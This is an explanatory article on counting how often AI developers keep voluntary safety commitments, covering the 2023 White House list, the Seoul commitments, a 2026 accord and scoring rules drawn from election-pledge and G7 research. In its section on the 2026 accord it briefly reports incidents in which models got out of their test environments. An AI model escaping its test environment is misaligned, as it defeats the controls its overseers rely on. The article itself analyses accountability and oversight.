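# How often AI developers keep their safety commitments, counted by type of commitment

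## What have AI developers promised, and what is an adherence rate?

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have made many public promises about safety. They have told governments that they will test new models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report on their weaknesses. Many have also published their own policies on when they would hold a model back. Here, *commitment* means any public statement by a company that it will do, or refrain from doing, something for safety. Most commitments are voluntary, and a company that ignores a voluntary one pays no fine.

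An *adherence rate* is the number of commitments a company has kept, divided by the number that applied to it and had fallen due. Journalists and campaigners have compiled long lists of broken promises, but far fewer people have also counted the kept ones. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the first comprehensive attempt to count both for a set of promises to a government, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

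Most of the commitments counted come from a list that companies gave the White House in 2023, a second list from a 2024 summit in Seoul, and companies' own safety policies. Six companies signed another accord at the White House in September 2026.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed the first list in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, after it launched its Apple Intelligence product. All of them accepted the same eight commitments:

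1. Red-teaming: have staff and outsiders attack a model to find dangerous behaviour, for example in hacking or in chemical, biological and nuclear matters.
2. Information sharing: tell other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and about attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Model-weight security: protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against thieves and disloyal insiders.
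4. Third-party reporting: offer bounties to outsiders who find vulnerabilities.
5. Watermarking and provenance: give people a way to tell whether AI produced a picture or a recording.
6. Public reporting: publish what models can do, where they fail and which uses suit them.
7. Research on societal risks, including bias, privacy and harm to children.
8. Work on society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer detection, and on AI education for students, workers and citizens.

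The list had no deadlines. The White House described the commitments as ones the companies had chosen "to undertake immediately", and the companies said they intended to follow them until regulation on the same issues took effect. President Biden's executive order on AI has since been revoked, but nobody withdrew the commitments his administration had asked for.

The White House changed which models the list covered between the first round of signing and the second. The July text applied to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The September text applied to models more powerful than the best one the signing company had produced. The two versions are nearly equivalent for a company at the frontier. But a company whose best model trailed GPT-4 could have released one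 model after another under the July wording without the commitments covering any of them, while under the September wording each new best model counts. The change therefore gave such a company many more occasions to keep or break its promises, even if its behavior stayed the same.

The White House set up no mechanism to monitor what the companies did or to inform the public about it, which Wang and colleagues call a design flaw. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliges a company to publish anything. A company might run an excellent programme against insider threats and never mention it, perhaps for good security reasons. An outside scorer can therefore measure only *documented fulfilment*, meaning fulfilment that public documents confirm. Without such documents, the scorer can't tell whether the company broke its promise or kept it without saying so.

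### The Seoul commitments and companies' own frameworks

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had already signed the White House list. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and xAI from the United States. The number of signatories later rose to 20. The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records the last additions on 7 February 2025.

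The main promise at Seoul had a date and a visible product. Each signatory undertook to publish a *safety framework* by the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The full text, which an archive of AI policy documents reproduces as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lays down what the companies have to work out:

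- thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it, with an explanation of how the company chose them;
- assessments of whether a model has crossed a threshold or is close to doing so;
- the measures that will keep risks below the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights;
- the steps the company will take if a model reaches a threshold anyway. In the extreme case, where no measure is enough, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model at all.

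The signatories also affirmed a set of "current best practices" that match the eight White House commitments item for item. Nine companies therefore promised to red-team their models in both lists, and adding the lists together would count that promise twice for each company.

As in 2023, the text covers only some models. It defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a signatory without such a system could argue that the commitments do not yet apply to it.

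No independent body was assigned to verify any of this. The companies promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except for details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They also promised to share more with their home governments "as appropriate" and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging whether a company follows its own framework. The main promise is still easier to check than most of the White House list, because anyone could look for a framework on a company's website on the day of the French summit.

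A company that published a safety framework kept its Seoul commitment to do so and made new commitments in the framework itself. The best-known frameworks, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, date from 2023, before Seoul. Each company writes its own, so there are no co-signatories and no common wording. The promises are largely conditional: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will take certain precautions before going further. Until a model reaches that point, the company can neither keep nor break the promise. The company can also change the text. The Seoul commitments expressly allow a signatory's approach to "evolve" if it publishes the change and its reasons, and they leave each company to set up its own internal system of accountability.

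### The September 2026 accord

Six companies and President Trump signed the most recent list on 29 September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", after the term that Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Both accounts give the same signatories, date and four points. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed through their chief executives or founder, and OpenAI through its president, Greg Brockman. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so some later reports list SpaceX as the signatory. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, reported that Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed in 2023 and at Seoul, attended the meeting but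 did not sign.

The accord, a page of text and a page of signatures, calls for four layers of control. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and after release. These controls are also supposed to stop models from hacking into systems, which Mascellino connects with recent incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models got out of their test environments. The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work, and the third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing. The fourth is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

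The accord thus includes a promise of checking, unlike the lists of 2023 and 2024. But each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's own board. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a means of enforcing it. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the arrangement, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The text leaves room for later laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads the accord as industry self-regulation made official, and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would call it only "a start".

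The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board committee has the same January date but is weaker. The companies "will aim to" have the committee meet and review compliance with the accord, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company whose committee first meets in March could therefore still say that it had aimed to meet the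 date. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can fully keep its December promise to hire an auditor by signing a contract.

### From a list of breaches to a rate

Written out, the measure is:

adherence rate = commitments kept ÷ commitments that applied and had fallen due

The *denominator*, the lower part of the fraction, is the total number of commitments, or of occasions for keeping them, that a scorer considers. It includes only commitments that apply to the company and have come due, which excludes many. Half of the 16 White House signatories had no model that produced sound or images when Wang and colleagues scored them, so the promise to label such material did not really apply to them. A framework's promise to hold back a dangerous model comes due only when a model crosses the threshold. None of the September 2026 accord's December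 deadlines had arrived by 6 December 2026, so the companies had broken none of the promises due then but had not yet had to keep any. The adherence rate for those promises was zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

People who collect breaches usually leave out the denominator, which is the number of promises that had fallen due. Suppose a critic lists ten promises that a company broke, and the company kept all the others that had fallen due. If 12 had fallen due in total, it kept two, and its adherence rate is 2 ÷ 12, or about 17 per cent. If 200 had fallen due, it kept 190, and the rate is 95 per cent. The real rate could be lower in either case, since the critic may have missed breaches that left no public trace.

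*Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, lists statements by AI companies and their leaders beside conduct that ControlAI considers inconsistent with them. For example, it pairs Anthropic's statement that it will not work to advance the state of the art with its later release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model it advertised as better than its competitors. It also pairs OpenAI's explanation that it is a non-profit in order to stay accountable to humanity with a report that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told shareholders it might become a for-profit corporation.

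Some of these pairs may well describe breaches, so the list can help show whether AI companies ever break their promises, but not how often. ControlAI set out to collect contradictions, so its entries on the two companies include no promise that either of them kept and no total of the promises they made. Several entries do not contain a commitment. For example, Altman's remark that AI going wrong could mean "lights out for all of us" is a prediction, so he broke no promise by sounding calmer later.

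The length of a list of broken commitments also depends on how much the company promised. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, did not sign the September 2026 accord, so they cannot break it.

Even with a sound denominator, a single rate mixes promises of very different kinds. A *commitment type* is the kind of action a company promises, such as testing, reporting, security, information sharing or pausing. If the company with 200 promises due and ten breaches had made exactly ten promises to pause work on a dangerous model, and had broken all ten, its overall rate would still be 95 per cent but its rate for pausing would be zero. A reader who saw only the overall figure could wrongly trust the company to pause. Real scores also differ by type, though less sharply. Wang and colleagues found an average score of 53 per cent across the White House commitments, but all 16 companies earned the point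 for reporting what their models can do, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government.

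## What counts as one commitment?

To calculate how often companies keep their commitments, a scorer has to decide where one commitment ends and the next begins, and company documents rarely make that clear. The White House list has eight numbered commitments, but some include half a dozen different promises. A company can keep some of those promises and not others, so a single yes or no for each numbered commitment would hide partial compliance.

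### Splitting the White House list

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 *indicators*, narrow questions with a definite answer, each based on words from the White House text. They applied each indicator to all 16 signatories, giving 480 pairs of a company and an indicator. They gave a pair one point if they found company documents showing that the company had taken the action in question, and zero otherwise, even for partial compliance. A company's overall score is its points divided by 30.

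The seventh commitment shows how Wang and colleagues divided the text into indicators. In one sentence, the companies commit to empowering trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with misuse of a product), advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children and proactively managing the risks of AI. Wang and colleagues made an indicator out of each of the first four items and none out of the fifth. They divided other passages more finely, making two indicators out of the phrase "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" and two out of a phrase about marking "audio or visual content". But they made only one out of the red-teaming text, which lists five areas of risk that need significant attention, from weapons to models that copy themselves. Five separate indicators would have been just as faithful to the text. With only one, a company that tested for four of the areas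 gets the same zero as a company that tested for none.

These choices also set the weights, because every indicator is worth one point:

| Commitment | Indicators | Share of a company's score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 10% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 13% |
| Model-weight security | 3 | 10% |
| Third-party reporting | 2 | 7% |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 13% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 23% |
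| Research on societal risks | 4 | 13% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 10% |

Public reporting therefore counts three and a half times as much as third-party reporting. The ratio arises because the text lists many things to report and only a couple of things to do about bounties, not because the White House ranked the commitments that way. If the eight commitments had equal weights of 12.5 per cent, the average score across companies would fall from 53 to 49 per cent.

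### Telling a promise from an aspiration

Political scientists have been counting the promises in election manifestos for much longer. Voters in most countries believe that politicians break their promises, and researchers wanted to check whether they do. Naurin, Royed and Thomson (2019) write in *Party Mandates and Democracy* that most earlier studies covered one country or a few, and that researchers had not fully aligned their definitions of a pledge. The Comparative Party Pledges Project, to which all three belong, set out to fix both problems.

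*The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) gives the project's definition. A pledge commits a party to one specific action or outcome, and researchers must be able to determine clearly whether it happened. "We support" and "we favor" are enough, as long as the party backs the action unequivocally. But "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families" is rhetoric, despite its "we will", because no evidence could settle whether the government had done it.

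Even with this definition, researchers disagreed about what to count. Nine of them read part of the Canadian Conservative Party's 2008 manifesto and between them marked 99 statements as pledges. On average, two readers had both marked 74 per cent of the 99. This measure is strict, because a statement marked by only one reader lowered the figure for every pair. Agreement in separate tests within the country studies was 80 to 94 per cent. Agreement on fulfilment was higher. When seven researchers sorted 40 pledges into fully, partially or not fulfilled, the average pair agreed on 93 per cent.

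Two of the White House scorers judged all 480 pairs independently and agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent, before the whole team discussed the rest. They agreed no more often than the manifesto researchers, even though they had only two marks to choose from. One reason is that the country expert in the manifesto test gave everyone the same evidence. But Wang and colleagues name the ambiguous wording of the commitments, and doubt about how they apply to each company, as a core source of disagreement. They also worked out their detailed criteria while scoring, as disagreements came up.

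"Protect children" is hard to score because it can mean very different things, such as blocking the generation of child abuse images or monitoring how young children use a chatbot. Meta got the point for its partnership with two child-protection organisations. Another scorer could have defended giving it a zero, because Meta encrypts messages on its platforms from end to end, so nobody can detect when abusers use them to exploit children. Under the election definition, "protect children" would probably count as rhetoric and be excluded. Wang and colleagues consider all four indicators from that sentence exceptionally broad, and without them the list would shrink to 26 indicators and 416 pairs.

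Another indicator measures whether a company belongs to a forum that shares information on risks. It is based on a White House sentence stating that such a forum "can facilitate the sharing of information" about new capabilities and threats. That sentence describes what a forum might do and is hard to read as a promise by a company. Nine of the 16 companies nevertheless scored zero on this indicator.

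A recent commitment by Anthropic is much easier to count. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that the company would adopt a short waiting period "as an experiment". Each time Anthropic finishes training a model that pushes the frontier forward, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate, but even a weak commitment can be counted if it is specific. This one specifies what Anthropic won't do, when the wait starts and how long it lasts. Each new frontier model adds one to the denominator, so if Anthropic trains four such models and waits the full 14 days with three of them, its adherence rate is 75 per cent.

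Outsiders would still struggle to work out the numerator. Anthropic judges which models advance the frontier, and the public can't see when training ends or what staff do with a model afterwards. The release date is only a rough guide, because the commitment's time period starts when training ends, even for a model that Anthropic never releases.

Plans can also be hard to tell apart from commitments. AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on safety, advised them to explain what they plan to do in various situations but to keep those plans distinct from binding commitments. Where a company blurs the two, the scorer has to decide which statements count as commitments. Under the election definition, even the September 2026 promise that companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet arguably counts as a pledge, because anyone with access to the minutes could tell whether the committee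 met. It makes sense to record the exact verb, so that readers who reject the softer promises can leave them out and recalculate the rate.

### The disputed promise to Britain

In one well-known case, people disagree about whether AI developers made a commitment. Many critics believe that in 2023 the leading developers promised to let the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute, test their models before release.

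In June 2023, the UK prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models. According to TNW's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023), it was unclear what the companies had agreed to share. At the end of the AI summit at Bletchley Park that November, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to test new models together before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". The UK government used stronger language in its summary of the summit, writing that countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. Axios also described it as a commitment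 in its headline, *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023).

The UK government published a much weaker text from the session on testing, *Safety Testing* (2023). In it, political leaders and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating on testing, and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. Governments are to see that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in their own countries, which for most of these companies means the United States. The text contains no promise by any company to give the British institute a model.

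In spring 2024, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, treated the promise as broken. Citing Politico, it said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share their models with the institute before deployment and that only Google DeepMind had done so. It concluded that people should not trust AI companies to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. Readers objected in the comments. One had found no good source for the commitment, and another suspected that its only basis was the session at the summit. A third thought a verbal agreement likely, partly because the companies had not denied one when journalists asked, but conceded that nobody could say they had violated "specific concrete commitments released in writing". One of the newsletter's writers then reworded its opening to describe the evidence more clearly.

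The rate depends on which reading is used. If Sunak's speech establishes a promise, one of the four companies in the newsletter kept it, and the rate is 25 per cent. If only the published text counts, no company had a promise to keep, and the rate is undefined. Even on the first reading, a promise about testing before release comes due only when a company releases something, and the only release named in the newsletter was Anthropic's Claude 3.

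The published text is better evidence of what the companies agreed to than a speech by a politician who wants to announce a success. The companies may have said more in private, but only a company's own public statements count as commitments here. The alleged promise therefore belongs on a separate list of disputed promises and is not included in the denominator.

The question came up again in September 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released its Mythos 5.1 model without giving it to the institute first, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The newspaper said this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, which seems to conflict with what the newsletter said about Claude 3. Later that month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new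 AI models*, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British testers until US authorities had examined them. Both reports describe a change from the usual practice, but neither establishes a breach unless the scorer can also point to a commitment.

### Repeated, conditional and recurring promises

After deciding that a statement is a promise, a scorer may still be unsure how many times to count it. Suppose a company has made four different promises and kept only the one on red-teaming, so its adherence rate is 25 per cent. If that promise appears in three documents and the scorer counts it three times, the company has kept three promises out of six, and its rate doubles to 50 per cent without any change in what it did.

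Thomson and colleagues dealt with a related problem in coalition governments, where several governing parties may have made the same pledge. In their statistical models, they counted identical or similar pledges only once. They treated two pledges as similar if fulfilling one would at least partly fulfil the other. For example, if one party promised to cut a tax rate from 20 to 15 per cent and another promised to cut it from 20 to 17.5 per cent, a cut to 15 per cent would fulfil both pledges.

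The same test works for the documents of a single AI company. Anthropic has already identified some overlaps on a web page that lists its commitments and shows where the White House list, the Seoul commitments and a G7 code of conduct cover the same ground. When a scorer merges promises that differ in scope, the merged entry needs the wider scope. For example, the Seoul text would cover a model that only matched the best existing models, but the White House text of July 2023 would not. The merged entry should also stay open until the company has withdrawn the promise from every document that contains it.

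Conditional promises can produce almost any rate, depending on how they are scored. For example, a company's safety framework might contain ten promises of the form "if a model can do this, we will take that precaution", when none of its models has reached any of the thresholds. A scorer who counts every unbroken promise as kept will report 100 per cent, while one who requires documents showing that the company took the precautions will report zero. Neither figure measures how well the company keeps its promises, because none of the ten has fallen due.

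A scorer should still count the framework's promise to test whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is a separate promise that comes due with each model the framework covers, so a scorer can count it from the start. It matters because the developer usually runs these tests, and a developer that never tests will never find that a model has crossed a threshold.

AI Lab Watch favours conditional commitments, since people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on what to do if certain warning signs appear. For measures that would heavily burden one company and achieve little unless its rivals joined in, it suggests that the company commit to act if it gets assurance that all other frontier developers will do the same, and explain how it could get that assurance. The explanation deserves its own entry in a register, because otherwise a company could make the promise, never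 seek the assurance and still have a clean record.

Other promises must be kept repeatedly. Under the White House text, companies are to use outside experts in red-teaming "for all major public releases of new models within scope". Wang and colleagues judged indicators of this sort by each company's flagship model at the end of 2024. A company that released five models and brought in outsiders for four would score 80 per cent if every release counted. Judged by its flagship alone, it would score either 100 per cent or zero, depending on whether the flagship was the model it had skipped.

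A drawback of counting by release is that companies with many releases dominate the total. If one company keeps its promise for nine releases out of ten and another for neither of its two, the pooled rate is 9 ÷ 12, or 75 per cent, but the average of the two companies' rates is 45 per cent. Readers need to know whether a rate is pooled across releases or averaged across companies. Some commitments, such as running a programme to detect insider threats, are continuous, and a scorer could check those once a year on a fixed date.

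### Promises that do not apply or are not yet due

The White House scoring had no mark for "does not apply", so companies had to receive a one or a zero even on commitments that did not apply to them. The eight companies without audio or visual models could still get the watermarking points. Each of those points is a *vacuous pass*, a point awarded because the commitment did not apply. The watermarking commitment has four indicators, so up to 32 of the 480 company-indicator pairs may be vacuous passes. For model-weight security, the lack of a "does not apply" mark could instead lower scores. Wang and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to ask companies that largely do not develop models to strengthen protection of model weights. Such companies have little model-weight security to document, and they normally score zero without documents. Excluding pairs where the commitment does not apply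 from both the numerator and the denominator would treat the two cases alike.

Timing raises a similar problem when a list has no deadlines. Apple signed the White House commitments in July 2024, and the scorers stopped collecting evidence on 31 December. Apple therefore had about five months to act and publish, while every other signatory had more than 15. Its score of 13 per cent, the lowest, may partly reflect the shorter time. If the scorers had allowed each company a year before its promises fell due, Apple's 30 pairs would have dropped out and 450 would have remained. The scorer has to assume a due date, whether that is the day of signing or the end of a grace period.

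Election researchers also separate promises to change something from promises to leave it alone. In the manuscript of their study, Thomson and colleagues found that governing parties had at least partly fulfilled 5,044 of 8,547 pledges, or 59 per cent. The 8,547 included 755 promises to keep the status quo, of which the parties fulfilled 89 per cent. Excluding these lowers the overall rate only to 56 per cent, because they are rare in manifestos. They may be more common in AI, where a company can promise to continue what it already does for commercial reasons, so a kept promise may have changed nothing. All 16 White House signatories reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces.

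### Rules for a register of commitments

A register built on the following rules would give different scorers the same denominator, or at least let them see where their denominators differ.

1. Enter only what the company itself has said or signed in public, with the exact words, the source and the date. Keep a separate list for promises known only from other people's accounts.
2. Give each action or outcome its own entry, and write down beforehand what evidence would show that the company had kept the promise. If no evidence could show that, leave the statement out.
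3. Enter a repeated promise once, with its strictest wording, its widest scope and every document that contains it.
4. Split a conditional promise into a promise to check for the condition and a promise to act on it. Count the second only once the condition has been met.
5. Count a recurring promise once for each model or release, and a standing duty once a year. Give each company's rate before pooling them.
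6. Mark entries that do not apply or are not yet due, and keep them out of both halves of the fraction.
7. Flag promises to continue an existing practice, so that readers can see the rate with and without them.
8. Fix the entries and their weights before looking up what any company did.

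## How should partly kept, late and withdrawn commitments be scored?

Many commitments turn out to be neither clearly kept nor clearly broken. Take an invented company with ten of them. It kept four in full and on time, and the other six went like this:

- It partly kept two. It tested a model for four of the five dangers it had promised to test for, and it published a report on what the model can do but left out the promised part on where the model fails.
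- It published its safety framework three months late.
- It withdrew a promise to pause development before any model had reached the threshold for pausing.
- It promised a programme against insider threats, and no public document shows whether the programme exists.
- It promised to watermark AI-generated audio, but none of its models produces audio.

A scorer can get very different adherence rates out of this one record:

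| Scoring rule | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the commitments kept in full and on time, out of all ten | 4 ÷ 10 | 40% |
| Give half credit for partly kept and late ones, and leave out the one that does not apply | 5.5 ÷ 9 | 61% |
| Do the same, but also leave out the withdrawn one and the one without evidence | 5.5 ÷ 7 | 79% |
| Leave out the one that does not apply, and count everything the company did not withdraw as kept | 8 ÷ 9 | 89% |

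The company loses a point for not watermarking audio that it doesn't make, so the 40 per cent is too harsh. But the 89 per cent is too generous, because it includes full credit for an insider-threat programme that may not exist.

The size of the partial credit matters less here than which commitments are left out. Giving a quarter or three quarters of a point instead of a half would change the 61 per cent to 53 or 69 per cent. Leaving out two awkward commitments raises it to 79 per cent.

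### Yes or no

The simplest rule is to score each indicator yes or no, as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments. They chose this rule because it makes scoring simpler and leaves less room for subjective judgement. They concede that it can lose valuable information, and they published the evidence behind each score so that others can score it differently.

Under the scorers' rule, the invented company would get 6 points out of 10. Four are for the commitments it kept. It gets a fifth for the late framework, because the White House list had no deadlines and the scorers accepted any document they found by their closing date. The sixth is for the audio watermark, which counts as a pass because that commitment didn't apply to the company.

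The two partly kept commitments score zero, as some real companies' commitments did. Salesforce had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got a zero for internal red-teaming because there was no evidence that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Amazon described several rounds of red-teaming on safety, security, privacy and fairness. It got a zero for coverage of risks because there was no evidence that it had tested whether its models could copy themselves, or what happens when they use tools and interact with other systems. OpenAI and Microsoft set up a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities. OpenAI got no point for helping citizens understand AI because the fund's description mentions the technology's capabilities but not its nature, limitations or impact, which the White House text also lists.

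A reader who sees only a score of zero can't tell whether the company did most of what it promised, did nothing, or did everything without disclosing it.

Yes/no scoring still requires judgement, because the scorer has to decide how much a developer must do to earn a yes. Four decisions on the White House commitments were close enough that another scorer might have decided differently.

Meta got its point for protecting children because it partners with child-protection organisations, even though message encryption on its platforms can hide abuse. To hold all companies to the same baseline, Wang and colleagues credited any company that took steps in line with a commitment, even if it also did things that contradicted it. This is consistent, but the point shows only that Meta did something for children. Meta would have kept it no matter how harmful its other conduct was, as long as the partnerships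 continued.

The scorers were stricter with Salesforce, which says it rewards outsiders who find vulnerabilities through a bug bounty programme aimed at preventing AI-powered cyber threats. Salesforce got zero on both bounty indicators because it does not specify that the programme covers its own AI systems, though the programme may well cover them. Adobe got one of the two points for extending its existing programme to Firefly, its image generator, so Salesforce might have earned a point with a single sentence on its website saying that its programme covers its AI systems.

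Meta also claimed to have kept the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about what its models can and can't do. Wang and colleagues counted that material towards public reporting, but they accepted only non-public information as information sharing. This seems right, since otherwise a company could satisfy both commitments with one document. Meta still got the point for sharing information with other companies because it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association through which members exchange information.

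The fourth ruling concerned the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group set up by a government standards agency. All 16 companies belonged to it, which earned each of them the point for joining a forum. Membership did not earn the point for joining a forum that shares information on risks, because it was unclear whether the consortium does that. It also did not count as sharing information with the government, because the scorers found no evidence that companies pass on non-public information through the consortium. OpenAI and Anthropic got the government point for separate agreements that give the institute access to their models. Accepting membership for all three indicators would have added 23 points, nine for sharing information on risks and 14 for sharing it with the government.

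### Partial credit

The obvious way to recover the lost information is to add a "partly kept" mark. The election researchers have one, but their overall figure of 59 per cent counts partially fulfilled pledges the same as fully fulfilled ones. If a scorer did the same for the invented company and marked the late framework as partly kept, the company's rate would be 7 ÷ 9, or 78 per cent.

The G7 Research Group, based at the University of Toronto, has scored the promises of G7 summits since 1996, and it gives partial compliance its own value. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) sets out the scale:

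- +1 for full or nearly full compliance
- 0 for partial compliance, or for work that a government has started but not finished by the next summit
- −1 for complete or nearly complete failure, or for action against the commitment

The group averages these marks and often converts the average into a percentage:

percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

A score of 0 therefore becomes 50 per cent, which is the same as half credit. Suppose the scorer gives the invented company −1 for the withdrawn promise and 0 for the late framework, and leaves out the audio promise. If the insider-threat promise also gets −1, the result is the 61 per cent from the table. But under the group's template, analysts should leave out scores that have no data. Leaving out the insider-threat promise for that reason gives 5.5 ÷ 8, or 69 per cent.

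At the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the leaders made 148 commitments. The group scored 20 of them for seven countries and the European Union, which gives 160 scores. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives the average as +0.61, which this conversion turns into 80 per cent. Of the 160 scores, 106 were +1, 45 were 0 and nine were −1, so the members fully complied in 66 per cent of cases and at least partly complied in 94 per cent. The published 80 per cent is halfway between these two figures, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the members kept four promises out of five.

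The percentage is most misleading when no member has fully kept a commitment. The leaders said they would develop a roadmap for a market in critical minerals based on common standards. By June 2026, five members had scored 0 on this commitment and three had scored −1. None had fully complied, yet its overall score was 31 per cent.

The middle mark, 0, also covers very different situations. A government gets a 0 if it did half of what it promised, but also if something outside the executive branch, such as a parliament, obstructed it. The Global Governance Program notes that countries whose constitutions prohibit them from complying have also received a 0. That converts to 50 per cent for a promise the country could never have kept. An AI company with no audio models would be in a similar position if a scorer gave it half a point for audio watermarking.

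The score for a commitment kept late depends on when the scorer checks it. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen report that the average score for the Kananaskis summit commitments was 75 per cent at the end of December 2025 and 80 per cent five months later. Over those five months, the score for protecting data and communications networks rose from 63 to 88 per cent, while the score for peace in the Middle East fell from 94 to 81 per cent.

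Vague deadlines make lateness even harder to score. In 2009, the G20 countries promised to phase out fossil fuel subsidies in the "medium term", which their leaders understood as five or six years. Under the manual's advice for the years after 2014, countries should get +1 if they have finished or will finish very soon, 0 if they are close and taking substantial measures, and −1 otherwise. A country that missed the deadline could therefore still get +1.

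Whether late work deserves any credit depends on the purpose of the promise. If a company publishes a safety framework three months late, it can still use the framework to make decisions about its next model. But if another company promised to test a model before release and tested it a month afterwards, people spent that month using an untested model. Giving the second company half credit would hide the fact that it broke its promise. A scorer should record both the due date and the completion date so that readers can apply their own rule.

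Some scorers use more than three levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates the text of companies' frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent. A framework gets 10 per cent on a criterion it barely acknowledges, 25 per cent on one it addresses partially with limited information, and 50 per cent on one it addresses moderately well but with important gaps. The steps are smaller near the ends of the scale than in the middle, because telling a brief mention from no mention takes more precision. Soft wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

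This scale measures the quality of a document, so a company could score highly and then ignore its own framework. A scorer could use similar steps for conduct, but would then have to decide whether a company's effort was worth 25 or 50 per cent, and two scorers might often disagree. Splitting the commitment further is usually easier. If each of the five dangers in the invented company's testing promise had its own yes/no indicator, the company would get four points out of five, or 80 per cent, and nobody would have to decide what partial testing is worth. Wang and colleagues point out that scorers can combine many small yes/no indicators into a more complex score. But splitting gives the testing promise five times the weight of an undivided promise unless the scorer corrects for that.

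### Letter grades from experts

Another approach is to show experts the evidence and ask them for a grade. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) did this for nine AI companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven experts then graded each company in each domain, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 2.66 (C+), and Mistral had the lowest, 0.33 (F).

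Unlike a checklist, experts can give a company credit for testing four dangers out of five, or mark it down for encrypting messages in a way that undermines its work on child protection. But outsiders can't reconstruct how the experts reached a grade, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The average is a C whether two experts both give a company a C or one gives it a B and the other a D. Nobody can work out a letter grade for the invented company, because it would depend on which of the ten promises each expert considered important.

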